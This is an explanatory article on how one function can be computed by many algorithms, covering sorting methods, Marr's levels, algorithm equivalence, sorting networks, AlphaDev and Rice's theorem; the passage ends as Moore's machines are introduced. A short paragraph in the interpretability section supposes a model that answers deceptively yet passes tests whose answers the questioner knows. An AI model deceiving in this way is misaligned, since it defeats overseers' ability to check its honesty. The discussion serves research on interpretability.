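# Different algorithms for the same function, and inferring an algorithm from input-output behaviour

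## Functions, algorithms and input-output behaviour

A function pairs each allowed input with one output, and an algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for getting from the input to the output. One function usually has many algorithms. Selection sort, merge sort and quicksort take different steps, but all turn the same unsorted list into the same sorted list. Someone who sees only the two lists does not know which steps were used. This is a practical problem with neural networks, because engineers train them on examples of correct answers and nobody writes down the procedure that a trained network ends up with.

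### One list, two procedures

Selection sort and insertion sort both put a list such as 7, 2, 9, 4 into ascending order. Selection sort, as Princeton University's *Elementary Sorts* describes it, finds the smallest item and swaps it with the first entry, then swaps the next smallest with the second entry, and so on to the end of the list. Insertion sort is roughly how people sort a hand of bridge cards, taking one card at a time and putting it in its place among the cards already in order. On a computer, each new item moves left, one swap at a time, past all the larger items before it.

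Sedgewick and Wayne's *Selection.java* implements selection sort as two nested loops, and the selection-sort half of the table follows its order of comparisons.

| Comparison | Selection sort | List afterwards | Insertion sort | List afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 < 7? yes | 7 2 9 4 | 2 < 7? yes | 2 7 9 4 |
| 2 | 9 < 2? no | 7 2 9 4 | 9 < 7? no | 2 7 9 4 |
| 3 | 4 < 2? no | 2 7 9 4 | 4 < 9? yes | 2 7 4 9 |
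| 4 | 9 < 7? no | 2 7 9 4 | 4 < 7? yes | 2 4 7 9 |
| 5 | 4 < 7? yes | 2 4 9 7 | 4 < 2? no | 2 4 7 9 |
| 6 | 7 < 9? yes | 2 4 7 9 | | |

During each pass of selection sort, a variable holds the position of the smallest item found so far. In the first pass, the first comparison sets it to the position of 2, and it stays there because 9 and 4 are both larger. The first swap therefore comes only after comparison 3. Selection sort compares 7 with 9 twice and never compares 4 with 9. Insertion sort makes only five comparisons and never compares 2 with 9. The sequence of intermediate steps that a procedure takes on one input is its *trace*. The two sorts produce the same output here through different traces.

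As a function, sorting pairs each list with its ordered version, so 7, 2, 9, 4 goes with 2, 4, 7, 9. The function doesn't specify any comparisons or swaps. A *program* is one written form of an algorithm. Yanofsky (2010), in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, arranges the three notions in layers, with many programs for each algorithm and many algorithms for each function. In Sedgewick and Wayne's program for selection sort, for instance, the outer loop runs once for every position, so the last pass exchanges the final item with itself. Another programmer might stop one pass earlier and make exactly the same comparisons. Most people would call that the same algorithm, though Yanofsky concedes that such judgements are subjective, and computer scientists still disagree about when two programs express the same algorithm.

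Two systems are *functionally equivalent* if they give the same output for every input in a stated *domain*, which is the set of inputs over which one compares them. On lists of distinct numbers, selection sort and insertion sort are equivalent. Now sort three playing cards by number: the five of hearts, the five of spades and the two of clubs, in that order. Selection sort swaps the two with the five of hearts, which lands behind the five of spades and stays there. Insertion sort moves the two leftwards past both fives and leaves the hearts in front of the spades. Both results are in correct numerical order, and they differ. (Programmers call a sort stable if it keeps tied items in their original order; selection sort in this form is not stable.)

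Shrinking the domain has the opposite effect. On the 24 possible orders of 2, 4, 7 and 9, both sorts give the same output as a program that ignores its input and always prints 2, 4, 7, 9. An observer who can only choose inputs from that domain and read the outputs has access only to the *input-output behaviour*, which is the same for all three programs. Yanofsky notes that there is no general method for deciding whether two arbitrary programs compute the same function.

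Selection sort and insertion sort are *comparison sorts*, which get information about the items only by comparing two at a time. The code on Princeton University's page accesses the data through one operation that compares items and another that exchanges them, so the same program can sort dates or names. Some other sorts use the values themselves. For example, counting sort, which suits whole numbers in a small range, tallies how often each value occurs and never compares two items.

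In most comparison sorts, earlier results affect what the procedure compares next. In the selection-sort column, comparison 2 is between 9 and the 2 in second place because that 2 had just turned out smaller than 7. Had it been larger, the procedure would have compared 9 with the item in first place. A *sorting network* (unrelated to neural networks) removes this dependence by using the same list of compare-and-swap steps for every input. Each step compares the items in two specified positions and swaps them if they are in the wrong order. Five steps are enough for four items: positions 1 and 2, then 3 and 4, then 1 and 3, then 2 and 4, then 2 and 3. On 7, 2, 9, 4, this network swaps at the first, second and last steps and produces 2, 4, 7, 9, with a different trace from the earlier ones.

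Princeton University's page also shows a longer network. Its first six steps amount to insertion sort, but they include the comparisons that the ordinary version skips once an item is in place. Whether these steps still count as insertion sort is a fair example of the disagreement over when two algorithms are the same.

### Marr's three levels

In the study of the brain, the standard way to distinguish what a system computes from how it computes it comes from the vision researcher David Marr. Marr (1982) explained the distinction with a supermarket cash register. The top level covers what the register does and why. It adds prices rather than multiplying them because addition fits what shoppers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods doesn't affect the total, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an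 item cancels its price. All of this holds however the register represents numbers.

The middle level contains the representation of the numbers and the algorithm that works on them. With Arabic numerals, the register can add the rightmost digits first and carry when the sum exceeds 9. The bottom level is the physical device. A child who adds on paper from right to left may be using the same algorithm as the register, on very different hardware.

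Input-output behaviour does not determine the middle level, the algorithm. For sorting, the top level is the ascending order, the bottom level might be a laptop or a person moving boxes, and selection sort and insertion sort differ at the middle level. Marr pointed out that several algorithms are often possible even after the representation is fixed, and that the choice among them may depend on speed, on tolerance of small errors in the data, or on whether the hardware does one thing at a time or many at once. An exercise on Princeton University's page gives the example of a shipping clerk who must put large crates in order in a warehouse with room for one spare crate. Reading a label takes the clerk almost no effort and moving a crate takes a lot, so selection sort is the better choice. On four crates in reverse order, insertion sort needs six swaps, while selection sort never needs more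 than three for four crates, leaving aside swaps of a crate with itself.

An earlier version of the scheme had four levels. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, put a separate level for mechanisms, such as adders and memories, between the algorithm and the basic components. The paper's example of one computation carried out by different algorithms was the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into waves of different frequencies. A digital computer can calculate it with a serial algorithm, the Fast Fourier Transform, while a laser and photographic plates can do it with a parallel optical one.

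The choice of representation also matters, because it makes some information easy to extract and other information hard. In decimal notation it is easy to see whether a number is a power of 10 but hard to see whether it is a power of 2, and in binary the reverse is true. A procedure that is convenient in one notation may be impractical in another. Multiplication, for example, is much harder in Roman numerals than in Arabic numerals.

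Marr had faced the problem of the middle level in his own research. He and Tomaso Poggio published an algorithm for stereo vision, the matching of the images from the two eyes, in 1976 and a different one in 1979. Experiments on human perception persuaded them that the brain uses something roughly like the second algorithm, not the first. Their theory of what the brain computes stayed the same. Marr argued that this kind of evidence can be trusted because different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when an experimenter pushes them to their limits or withholds information they need. So behaviour can be evidence against an algorithm, at least when the tests go beyond the easy cases.

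He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) apply Marr's levels to artificial neural networks, using the example of a language model that completes sentences grammatically. The claim that the model can do this is at the top level. A claim at the middle level would be that it first locates the subject of the sentence, then works out whether the subject is singular or plural, and then picks the matching verb. A claim at the bottom level would be that a particular set of neurons encodes singular and plural. He and colleagues observe that much of the research on networks has stayed at the bottom level, with some work beginning on the middle one. Knowing the bottom level completely is not enough to explain the other two. Biologists have mapped every neuron and connection of the worm *C. elegans*, but they note that the map alone was not enough to explain how the worm's nervous system produces its behaviour.

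### Training on answers

A neural network is a long calculation with many adjustable numbers, called weights. The input, encoded as numbers, passes through a series of layers, each of which multiplies, adds and applies another simple rule. The last layer produces the output. To train a network to sort, an engineer collects pairs, usually many thousands, each made up of a list and its sorted version, such as (7, 2, 9, 4) and (2, 4, 7, 9). The weights start out random, so the first outputs are nonsense. For each pair or small batch of pairs, the training program calculates a *loss*, a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. It then works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. The program repeats this until the loss is small.

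*Learning Internal Representations*, a chapter on this method from the 1980s, defines the error on one input-output pattern $p$ as

$$E_p = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j (t_{pj} - o_{pj})^2$$

where $t_{pj}$ is the target for output number $j$ and $o_{pj}$ is what the network actually produced there. The overall error is the sum over all patterns. If the network answers 7, 2, 9, 4 with 2.5, 4, 6.5, 9, the differences from the target are 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 0 in size, their squares add up to 0.5, and the error is 0.25.

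The loss formula contains only targets and outputs. Suppose one network sorts a list by repeatedly picking out the smallest remaining number, a second sorts by inserting each number into place, and a third has in effect stored the training lists with their answers. If all three give the same outputs on the training lists, they have exactly the same loss. Language models use a different loss, which depends on the probability the model gives to the correct next word or piece of a word, but it also measures only the output. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers because the training data do not specify what they should contain.

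Training may still favour some procedures over others. The number and type of layers may make one procedure easy to express and another impossible, and small adjustments from a random start may reach some procedures far more easily than others. Any such preference comes from something other than the loss, and identifying the preference takes experiments.

### Looking inside a network

Many of those experiments use transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer handles its input as a row of positions, one for each number or piece of a word. Its distinctive part is the *attention layer*, which calculates how much weight each position should give to the other positions it can draw on, then mixes in information from them in those proportions. In a transformer that has learned to output sorted lists, the position that has just received the 2 might give most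 of its weight to the 4 in the input, because 4 is the next number in the sorted list.

A *seed* is the number that sets a network's random starting weights. If two training runs use the same data and architecture but different seeds, any difference between the trained networks comes from their starting weights. Researchers compare such runs to see whether training produces the same procedure every time.

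In an *intervention*, the experimenter sets an internal value while the system is running and observes the effect on the output. For example, an experimenter could pause Sedgewick and Wayne's selection sort on 7, 2, 9, 4 after comparison 3, when the variable for the smallest item so far points to the 2, and make it point to the 4. The program then swaps the 4 into first place, carries on as usual, and returns 4, 2, 7, 9. This particular mistake is evidence that the program relies on a running minimum, which insertion sort does not keep. *Ablation* is an intervention that removes or blanks a part of the system, for example by setting the output of one attention layer in a network to zero, to check whether the system still gets its answers right. Unlike a program's named variables, a network's internal values are thousands or billions of unlabelled numbers, so someone has to propose what they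 stand for before an intervention can test the proposal.

Interpretability tries to explain a network's outputs from its inputs and its internal structure. He and colleagues write that explanations of mechanism could help to predict a network's behaviour across a wide range of situations. Tests cover only the situations someone has tried. For example, there are 94,109,400 ordered lists of four different whole numbers from 0 to 99, and a million tests would cover about one per cent of them. If a network sorted every list correctly except those made up of 96, 97, 98 and 99, it would fail on 24 lists, and a million random tests would miss all 24 about three times in four. The chance of finding such an error falls quickly as the lists get longer or the range of numbers gets wider.

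Which algorithm a model uses matters more for deception than for sorting. He et al. ask which of the possible algorithms behind deceptive behaviour a given model uses, and how it represents the truth. One model might report what it represents as true, while another reports whatever its questioner will accept. Both would pass the same tests as long as the questioner knows the right answers. Their answers could differ on questions the questioner can't answer, but there is no answer key for those questions.

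## How many algorithms sort a list

The number of algorithms that sort a list depends on when two procedures count as the same algorithm. If every program counts separately, there are infinitely many, because a programmer can always add a step that does nothing, such as swapping the first item with itself. If all programs that compute the same function count as one algorithm, there is only one. Yanofsky presents these as two extremes, with every other definition somewhere in between.

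In ordinary usage, too, an algorithm is more specific than a function but less specific than a program. Merge sort splits a list in half, sorts each half, then merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two front items. Quicksort picks one item as a *pivot*, moves smaller items to its left and larger ones to its right, then does the same to each side. If a teacher asks a class to program merge sort, the students will hand in many different programs, and the teacher will regard them all as merge sort and none of them as quicksort.

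### Drawing a line between programs

Yanofsky defines an algorithm as the set of all programs that express it. This follows Gottlob Frege's definition of number, in which 42 is the set of all sets with 42 members. The definition needs rules for deciding which programs express the same algorithm, and Yanofsky supplies a list. For example, two programs express the same algorithm if they differ only in the order of two unrelated processes. They also do so if one runs a loop *n* times and the other runs it *n* − 1 times and writes out the remaining round separately. The list covers only programs for *primitive recursive* functions, which are roughly those that a computer can calculate using loops with a number of rounds fixed in advance. Sorting is one of them. Yanofsky expects others to add or remove rules.

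Counting algorithms this way requires "the same algorithm" to divide programs into separate groups, so that if program A is the same algorithm as B, and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?*, argue that the ordinary notion doesn't meet this requirement. They were responding to the logician Richard Shore's request for a precise definition, and they discuss an earlier draft of Yanofsky's paper.

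One of their examples is how Blass puts exam papers in alphabetical order. He deals them into small stacks of about three to six papers, sorts each stack by insertion, and merges the stacks two at a time until one is left. For a class of 32, that means eight stacks of four. If he used sixteen stacks of two instead, he would do a bit less inserting and a bit more merging, and many people would say he was still using the same method. But a few such changes lead from pure insertion sort, with a single stack of 32, to pure merge sort, with 32 stacks of one.

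Someone could object that doubling the size of the stacks is not a small change, but quicksort can be changed in smaller steps. A common version leaves any segment of *M* or fewer items unsorted and finishes with one pass of insertion sort. Raising *M* from 10 to 11 looks like an implementation detail, but a programmer who keeps raising it by one will eventually have a program that sorts a list of 1,000 items by insertion alone. Blass and colleagues compare this to the paradox of the heap of sand, where no single grain makes the difference between a heap and a non-heap.

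People can also disagree about whether two programs use the same algorithm. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers repeatedly subtracts the smaller from the larger. Starting with 48 and 18, it gets 30 and 18, then 12 and 18, then 12 and 6, then 6 and 6, so the answer is 6. The modern textbook version usually divides and keeps the remainder, which takes three divisions for the same numbers. The subtraction version is slower, but a child who hasn't learned division can use it. Blass and colleagues point out that most mathematicians would still call either version the Euclidean algorithm.

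They think the purpose of the comparison matters even more than personal opinion. A difference in memory use may be irrelevant on a large computer but decisive on a phone. A mathematician who wants to use an algorithm in a proof cares about the idea behind it and may ignore both speed and memory. It is hard to see how one equivalence relation could serve all these purposes. Insertion sort and merge sort are still different algorithms, but any count of sorting algorithms depends on how we decide that two are the same, and is only as justified as our reason for deciding that way.

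Doubrovinski (2026), in *A metric on programs computing the same function*, replaces the yes-or-no relation with a distance. The basic ingredient is a rewriter (Doubrovinski's word is "interpreter"), a procedure that turns any program into a program that computes the same function. One rewriter might add a comment, and another might rename a variable. The complexity $K(s)$ of a rewriter $s$ is the length of its shortest description in a fixed programming language. To get from program $i$ to program $j$, one applies a chain of rewriters $s_1, \dots, s_n$. The distance is the complexity of the most complicated rewriter in the chain, for whichever chain makes this as low as possible:

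$$d(i,j) = \min_{\text{chains from } i \text{ to } j} \; \max_{m} K(s_m)$$

A rewriter must preserve the function of every program, so a simple rewriter cannot turn insertion sort into merge sort by pasting in merge sort as inactive text, one character at a time, and then flipping a switch to activate it. Pasting each character is simple and leaves the function unchanged, but a simple rewriter that flipped the switch would also flip it in programs whose active and inactive parts compute different functions. No general procedure can detect all of these programs. A legitimate rewriter would need built-in information about the particular programs for which the switch is safe, which would make it more complex.

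Doubrovinski proves that programs for the same function can be arbitrarily far apart. Suppose there were a maximum distance between sorting programs. Only finitely many rewriters have a complexity below any given limit, so a computer could start with one sorting program, apply those rewriters in every possible combination, and list all sorting programs and nothing else. Computability theory shows that no computer can produce such a list, so there is no maximum.

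For textbook sorts the distance is less useful. A rewriter can contain two short programs, replace one with the other, and leave everything else unchanged, so the distance is never much more than the combined length of the shortest descriptions of the two programs. Insertion sort and merge sort take a few lines each, so the distance between them is small. Doubrovinski also shows that, for functions with infinitely many inputs, no procedure can approximate the distance in general, not even a hypothetical one that could always tell whether a program will halt. It is an open question whether some short list of reasonable requirements would single out this distance.

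### Counting comparison trees

An exact count is possible under a stricter criterion, which treats two comparison sorts as the same if they have the same *comparison tree*. The tree records which two items the sort compares first, which two it compares next after each possible result, and so on until the order is determined. The count assumes that the items are distinct and that no sort makes a comparison whose result already follows from earlier ones.

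Let $L$ be the set of orders that are still possible after the answers so far. At the start it contains every order of the items. A pair $i, j$ is informative if $L$ contains some orders with $i$ first and others with $j$ first. Comparing an informative pair leaves either $L_{i<j}$, the orders in which $i$ precedes $j$, or $L_{j<i}$, the orders in which $j$ precedes $i$. The procedure can continue in any way after one answer and in any way after the other, so the numbers of continuations multiply. Adding up the products for all informative pairs gives the number of trees:

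$$T(L) = \sum_{\{i,j\}\ \text{informative}} T(L_{i<j}) \times T(L_{j<i})$$

When $L$ contains a single order, there is nothing left to ask and $T(L) = 1$.

With three items *a*, *b* and *c*, there are six possible orders and three possible first comparisons. Say the procedure compares *a* with *b* and *a* comes first. The remaining orders are *abc*, *acb* and *cab*, and the informative pairs are *a*, *c* and *b*, *c*. If the procedure compares *b* with *c* and *b* comes first, it has found the order *abc*. If *c* comes first, *acb* and *cab* remain, and only a comparison of *a* with *c* can decide between them. Comparing *a* with *c* first works out the same way, with one answer that settles the order and one that forces a third comparison. So there are two ways to continue. If *b* had come first in the opening comparison, there would also be two. The total is

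$$3 \times 2 \times 2 = 12.$$

In each of the 12 trees, two of the six orders take two comparisons and the other four take three. The worst case is therefore three comparisons, and the average over the six orders is (2 × 2 + 4 × 3)/6 = 8/3.

Four of the trees begin by comparing the first item with the second, and each of the four matches at least one familiar sort. The table leaves out any comparison whose result follows from earlier comparisons, such as the repeated comparisons in selection sort.

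| Second comparison | Sorts that make it on three items |
|---|---|
| Third item with the larger of the first two | Insertion sort, bubble sort |
| Third item with the smaller of the first two | Selection sort, merge sort |
| Third item with the first | Quicksort with the first item as pivot |
| Third item with the second | Quicksort with the second item as pivot |

Bubble sort goes through the list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are in the wrong order. Selection sort and merge sort have the same tree for three items, because merge sort combines a sorted pair with a single item by first comparing that item with the smaller of the pair, as selection sort does. With four items the trees differ, because after comparing the first two items, merge sort compares the third with the fourth, while selection sort compares the third with the smaller of the first two.

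The formula gives 15,746,400 trees for four items. There are six possible first comparisons, and each answer leaves 1,620 ways to continue, so the total is 6 × 1,620². Of the 1,620 continuations, 400 start by comparing the two items not yet compared, and 305 start with each of the other four informative pairs. Only 42,336 of the trees, about one in 370, never need more than five comparisons. No tree can always sort four items in four comparisons, because four yes-or-no answers distinguish at most 16 cases and the items have 24 possible orders.

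A comparison tree represents only the comparisons a sorting procedure makes. Two programs with the same tree can differ in everything else, including how they move items around, how much memory they use and what they do with ties.

### The families of sorting algorithms

The sorts people have designed and named are a tiny sample of these possibilities. Programmers usually group them by their basic operation. The table gives the approximate average number of comparisons that an ordinary version of each sort makes on 1,000 distinct items in random order. The figure for selection sort is exact.

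| Family | Basic operation | Comparisons | Extra memory | Stable (ties keep their order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Put each item in its place among those already sorted | 250,000 | Almost none | Yes |
| Selection | Find the smallest remaining item | 499,500 | Almost none | No |
| Exchange (bubble sort) | Swap neighbours in the wrong order | Just under 500,000 | Almost none | Yes |
| Merging | Combine sorted lists | 8,700 | A second list | Yes |
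| Partitioning (quicksort) | Divide items around a pivot | 11,000 | A short record of unfinished segments | No |
| Heap | Take the largest item from a partly ordered tree | 17,000 | Almost none | No |
| Radix | Distribute items by digit | None | A second list and some counters | Yes |

The fast comparison sorts make better use of the results of earlier comparisons. Selection sort finds the smallest item and then searches the rest almost from scratch, although it has already compared many of those items with each other. Heap sort also removes one extreme item at a time, but it stores the remaining items in a tree in which no item is smaller than the two below it, so the largest is always at the top. After removing it, the program only has to repair one path down the tree, which takes at most 18 comparisons for 1,000 items. Heap sort is in effect selection sort that keeps the results of past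 comparisons. It stores them in the order of the list itself, so it needs almost no extra space.

Any comparison sort needs at least 8,530 comparisons in the worst case to sort 1,000 items. Its decision tree must have a separate end point for each possible order, and there are so many orders that at least one path must be that long. Merge sort never uses more than 8,977 comparisons, but it needs a second list to merge into, while heap sort and quicksort rearrange the items within the original list.

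The order of the input also affects the families differently. Selection sort makes 499,500 comparisons whatever the order. On a list that is already sorted, insertion sort makes only 999, while quicksort with the first item as pivot makes 499,500, because every partition puts all the remaining items on one side. That is a reason to choose the pivot differently. Blass and colleagues mention a random item, or the median of the first, middle and last items, and ask whether these choices give different algorithms. They are one family in the table, but a programmer whose lists are often almost sorted would have good reason to separate them.

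Radix sort doesn't compare items with each other, so no comparison tree describes it. To sort 42, 17 and 12, it first groups the numbers by their last digit, which gives 42, 12, 17. It then groups them by their first digit, which gives 12, 17, 42. The second pass must keep 12 ahead of 17, so the method only works if each pass is stable, meaning that it keeps items with the same digit in their existing order. Radix sort also needs items made up of digits or letters, while a comparison sort needs only a rule for which of two items goes first.

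### Sorting networks

Sorting networks are easier to search exhaustively than other sorts because they use the same compare-and-swap steps for every input. Researchers call each step a comparator and each position in the list a channel. A network is a list of pairs of channels, and every comparator puts the smaller item in the earlier channel.

On three channels, the possible comparators are 1–2, 1–3 and 2–3. No network with two comparators sorts every list. There are 27 sequences of three comparators, and six of them work:

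- 1–2, 2–3, 1–2
- 1–3, 2–3, 1–2
- 2–3, 1–3, 1–2
- 1–2, 1–3, 2–3
- 1–3, 1–2, 2–3
- 2–3, 1–2, 2–3

In the top three networks, the second comparator compares the remaining item with the larger of the first two, and in the bottom three with the smaller. There are therefore only two networks if one ignores how the channels are numbered. These two are mirror images of each other, because reversing the order of the items makes the larger item the smaller one. So there are six networks, two or one, depending on which symmetries one ignores.

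These symmetries are essential for larger networks. The Bose–Nelson problem is to find the smallest number of comparators that can sort a given number of channels. Floyd and Knuth solved it for up to eight channels. More than 40 years later, Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues solved it for nine and ten in *Twenty-Five Comparators is Optimal when Sorting Nine Inputs (and Twenty-Nine for Ten)* (2014). Harder (2020) showed in *An Answer to the Bose–Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* that the next two values are 35 and 39.

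| Channels | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest comparators | 3 | 5 | 9 | 12 | 16 | 19 | 25 | 29 | 35 | 39 |

Networks with 35 comparators for 11 channels and 39 for 12 already existed. Harder proved that no smaller ones work, which for 11 channels meant ruling out every network with 34 comparators. A network sorts all lists if it sorts every list of 0s and 1s, so for 11 channels it is enough to consider 2,048 lists instead of the 39,916,800 orders of 11 distinct items. Harder's program tracks which 0–1 lists can remain after the comparators so far and works out how many more comparators are needed to sort them.

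Two sets need the same number of further comparators if they differ only in the numbering of the channels, or if swapping every 0 and 1 turns one set into the other. On 11 channels there are 55 possible first comparators and 54 different ones to follow each of them, so a network can begin in 2,970 ways. Symmetry reduces these to two, since the second comparator either uses two new channels or shares one with the first. The program can also skip a set if another candidate set, after renumbering, is contained in it, because adding lists to a set can never make it easier to sort.

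A theorem by Van Voorhis cuts the search further. Take a network on *n* channels, feed in the largest item on one channel, and follow it to the end. Removing that channel and all the comparators on the item's path leaves a network that still sorts the other *n* − 1 items. The paths from all the channels join up into a tree with *n* starting points, and at least one path in such a tree must pass through $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ comparators, where the brackets mean rounding up. So if $s(n)$ is the smallest possible size,

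$$s(n) \ge s(n-1) + \lceil \log_2 n \rceil.$$

With 35 comparators for 11 channels, the theorem gives at least 35 + 4 = 39 for 12, which matches the size of the known network. Harder extended the theorem to networks that only have to sort some lists, so that the program could apply it during the search. The program also produced a certificate for the result on 11 channels. A separate checker, which Harder had proved correct with the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, confirmed it. The result establishes the minimum size, but not how many different networks sort 11 channels with 35 comparators.

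The network with the fewest comparators is not necessarily the fastest, because comparators on separate channels can work at the same time. Hardware designers may therefore care more about the number of layers, or rounds of simultaneous comparisons. Bundala and Závodný, in *Optimal Sorting Networks* (2013), proved that seven layers are too few for 11 channels. One layer can take 35,696 forms, so there are more than 10<sup>31</sup> candidates with seven layers. *Optimal-Depth Sorting Networks* (2014) reports that, once the first layer is fixed, such a search needs only 7,916 of the 35,696 possible two-layer networks, or 88 if networks that differ only in the numbering of their channels count as one.

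No sorting network on ten channels has both the fewest possible comparators and the fewest possible layers. According to *Joint Size and Depth Optimization of Sorting Networks* (2018), a network with the minimum of 29 comparators needs eight layers, and reducing the layers to the minimum of seven raises the number of comparators to at least 31.

### Sorting three numbers in machine code

A processor has no single instruction for the compare-and-swap step on ordinary numbers, so programmers build it from smaller ones. On the common x86 processors, it takes four: one that copies a number so it isn't lost, one that compares two numbers, and two *conditional moves*, which copy a number only if the comparison has a certain result. A network with three comparators therefore needs 12 instructions. Loading three numbers from memory and writing them back takes six more, for a total of 18.

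Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, found a version with 17 instructions. Their system, AlphaDev, treats programming as a game in which each move adds one instruction. A neural network guides the search, and the reward depends on whether the program sorts a set of test lists and on how short or fast it is. For five numbers, AlphaDev found a program with 42 instructions, compared with 46 in the best human program. For four, it matched the human program at 28.

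In a list of three numbers *A*, *B* and *C*, the first comparator ensures that *B* is no larger than *C*. The rest of the network then calculates the smallest of all three numbers for the first place. The smaller of *A* and *B* is always the same number, so calculating that instead saves one instruction. The shortened program still gives the same output on every list of three numbers, but it is no longer a sorting network in the strict sense, because its last few instructions do not amount to a compare-and-swap on any two inputs.

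The AlphaDev team also claimed to have proved by brute force that "no program shorter than 17 instructions exists for sort3", the task of sorting three numbers. In response, *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) presented two shorter programs, one with 14 instructions that saves space with a loop and one with 15 instructions and no loop. The 15-instruction program makes all three comparisons, combines the results into a number, and uses that number to find each item's position in a table. Neri also wrote a simple C++ version that ran faster than AlphaDev's in his tests, even though recent compilers turned it into 18 instructions.

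Both sides were right, but about different sets of programs. In *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, Ullrich and Hack (2024) searched all programs made of copies, comparisons and conditional moves, which they presume were the instructions in the AlphaDev team's search. (A sorting kernel is a short program that sorts a fixed number of items.) They assume that the numbers are already in the processor's registers, its small internal storage slots, so they leave out the six instructions for loading and storing. Within these limits the shortest program has 11 instructions, which corresponds to AlphaDev's 17 when those six are included. Neri's loop and his table both require instructions outside this set. Ullrich and Hack need only 8 instructions if they also allow ones that directly calculate the smaller or larger of two numbers.

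They then listed every correct program of the minimum length and found 5,602. There is no limit to the number of longer ones, for the same reason as before. The count treats some programs as identical. For example, comparing *A* with *B* gives the same information as comparing *B* with *A*, so the search uses only one of them. If the smallest number doesn't have to end up in the first register and the largest in the last, there are 33,612 programs, exactly six times as many, as expected from the six ways of assigning three results to three registers.

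The 5,602 programs use only 23 distinct combinations of commands, and many differ only in the order of their instructions or in which register holds which value. By Yanofsky's rule about unrelated processes, reordering independent instructions does not change the algorithm. The variations do differ in speed, however. In Ullrich and Hack's test on lists of three numbers, the fastest program took 5.8 milliseconds and the slowest 10.9, although both have 11 instructions. The AlphaDev program took 6.7 milliseconds and came 1,494th in a ranking that also included some handwritten programs.

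Listing all the shortest correct programs was already impractical for four numbers. An exhaustive search, which took two weeks on a notebook computer, found no correct program with 19 instructions. The minimum is therefore 20, the number that the standard network of five comparators requires. A faster search that may discard some correct programs found 2,233,360 programs of that length, with 63 distinct combinations of commands.

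## What theorems say about inferring an algorithm from its outputs

Ullrich and Hack's 5,602 programs for sorting three numbers all compute the same function, so an observer can't tell from their outputs which one is running. It is easy to check that the programs compute the same function, because three numbers have only 13 possible arrangements, including ties, and programs built from comparisons and copies treat all lists with the same arrangement alike.

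Deciding whether two programs compute the same function is therefore a separate problem from identifying a hidden program from its outputs. Mathematicians have proved that both problems are unsolvable in general, for different reasons, and that extra assumptions about the programs can make either solvable.

### Whether two programs compute the same function

Some properties of a program depend only on the function it computes, such as whether it sorts every list correctly. Others depend on its code, such as whether it contains a loop. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no program can decide, for every program it receives, whether that program has a given property of the first kind. The only exceptions to this result, known as Rice's theorem, are properties that all programs have or that none have.

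The proof relies on the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a program will eventually stop on a given input. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Suppose someone had a perfect sort-checker, which could read any program and report whether it sorts every list. To find out whether a program *P* stops on some input, they could write a new program that runs *P* on that input, throws away the result, and then sorts its own list by insertion. The new program sorts every list if *P* stops, and never sorts anything if *P* runs forever. They could then tell from the sort-checker's report on the new program whether *P* stops, so a perfect sort-checker can't exist. The same argument explains why, as Yanofsky notes, no general method can decide whether two programs are equivalent. Anyone with such a method could use it as a sort-checker by comparing programs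 with insertion sort.

The same problem arises with programs that always finish. One such program sorts its list, runs *P* for as many steps as the list has items, and returns the sorted list backwards if *P* has stopped by then. If *P* stops after a million steps, the program sorts every shorter list correctly but fails on lists of a million or more distinct items, so a tester with long enough lists would catch the error. If *P* never stops, the program sorts every list correctly, but no amount of testing can confirm that.

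Rice's theorem rules out a single method for all programs. A particular program can still be proved correct, and for some restricted classes of programs a finite number of tests is enough. Sorting networks are one such class, because a network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s sorts every list. Harder used this fact, the *zero-one principle*, in the search on 11 channels. On three channels there are eight lists of 0s and 1s. The table shows what the network 1–2, 2–3, 1–2 does to each of them.

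| Input | After 1–2 | After 2–3 | After 1–2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 0 | 1 0 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 |

All eight outputs are in order, so the network sorts any three numbers. Only the input 1 1 0 needs the last comparator.

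If a network fails to sort a list of numbers, its output has a larger number somewhere before a smaller number *s*. If we replace *s* and everything no larger than *s* in the input with 0, and everything else with 1, each comparator does to the 0s and 1s what it did to the numbers they replaced. (Swapping two equal digits makes no difference.) The new output therefore has a 1 before a 0, so the network also fails on a list of 0s and 1s. For example, the first two comparators alone turn 3, 2, 1 into 2, 1, 3, in which 2 comes before 1. With *s* = 1, the input becomes 1, 1, 0 and the output 1, 0, 1.

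With three channels the principle saves no work, because three different numbers can be ordered in only six ways, but the saving grows quickly as the number of channels increases.

The eight tests are conclusive only if the box contains a sorting network. Another program might count the 0s in its input, print that many 0s, and fill the remaining places with 1s. It would pass all eight tests but turn 7, 2, 9 into 1, 1, 1. The tester has to know what kind of program is in the box and can't learn this from the tests.

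### Moore's machines

Edward Moore studied the closed-box problem in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). An experimenter chooses a machine's inputs and sees its outputs, but never sees its internal states. The machine has a finite number of states, each with an output, and its current state and the input determine its next state.

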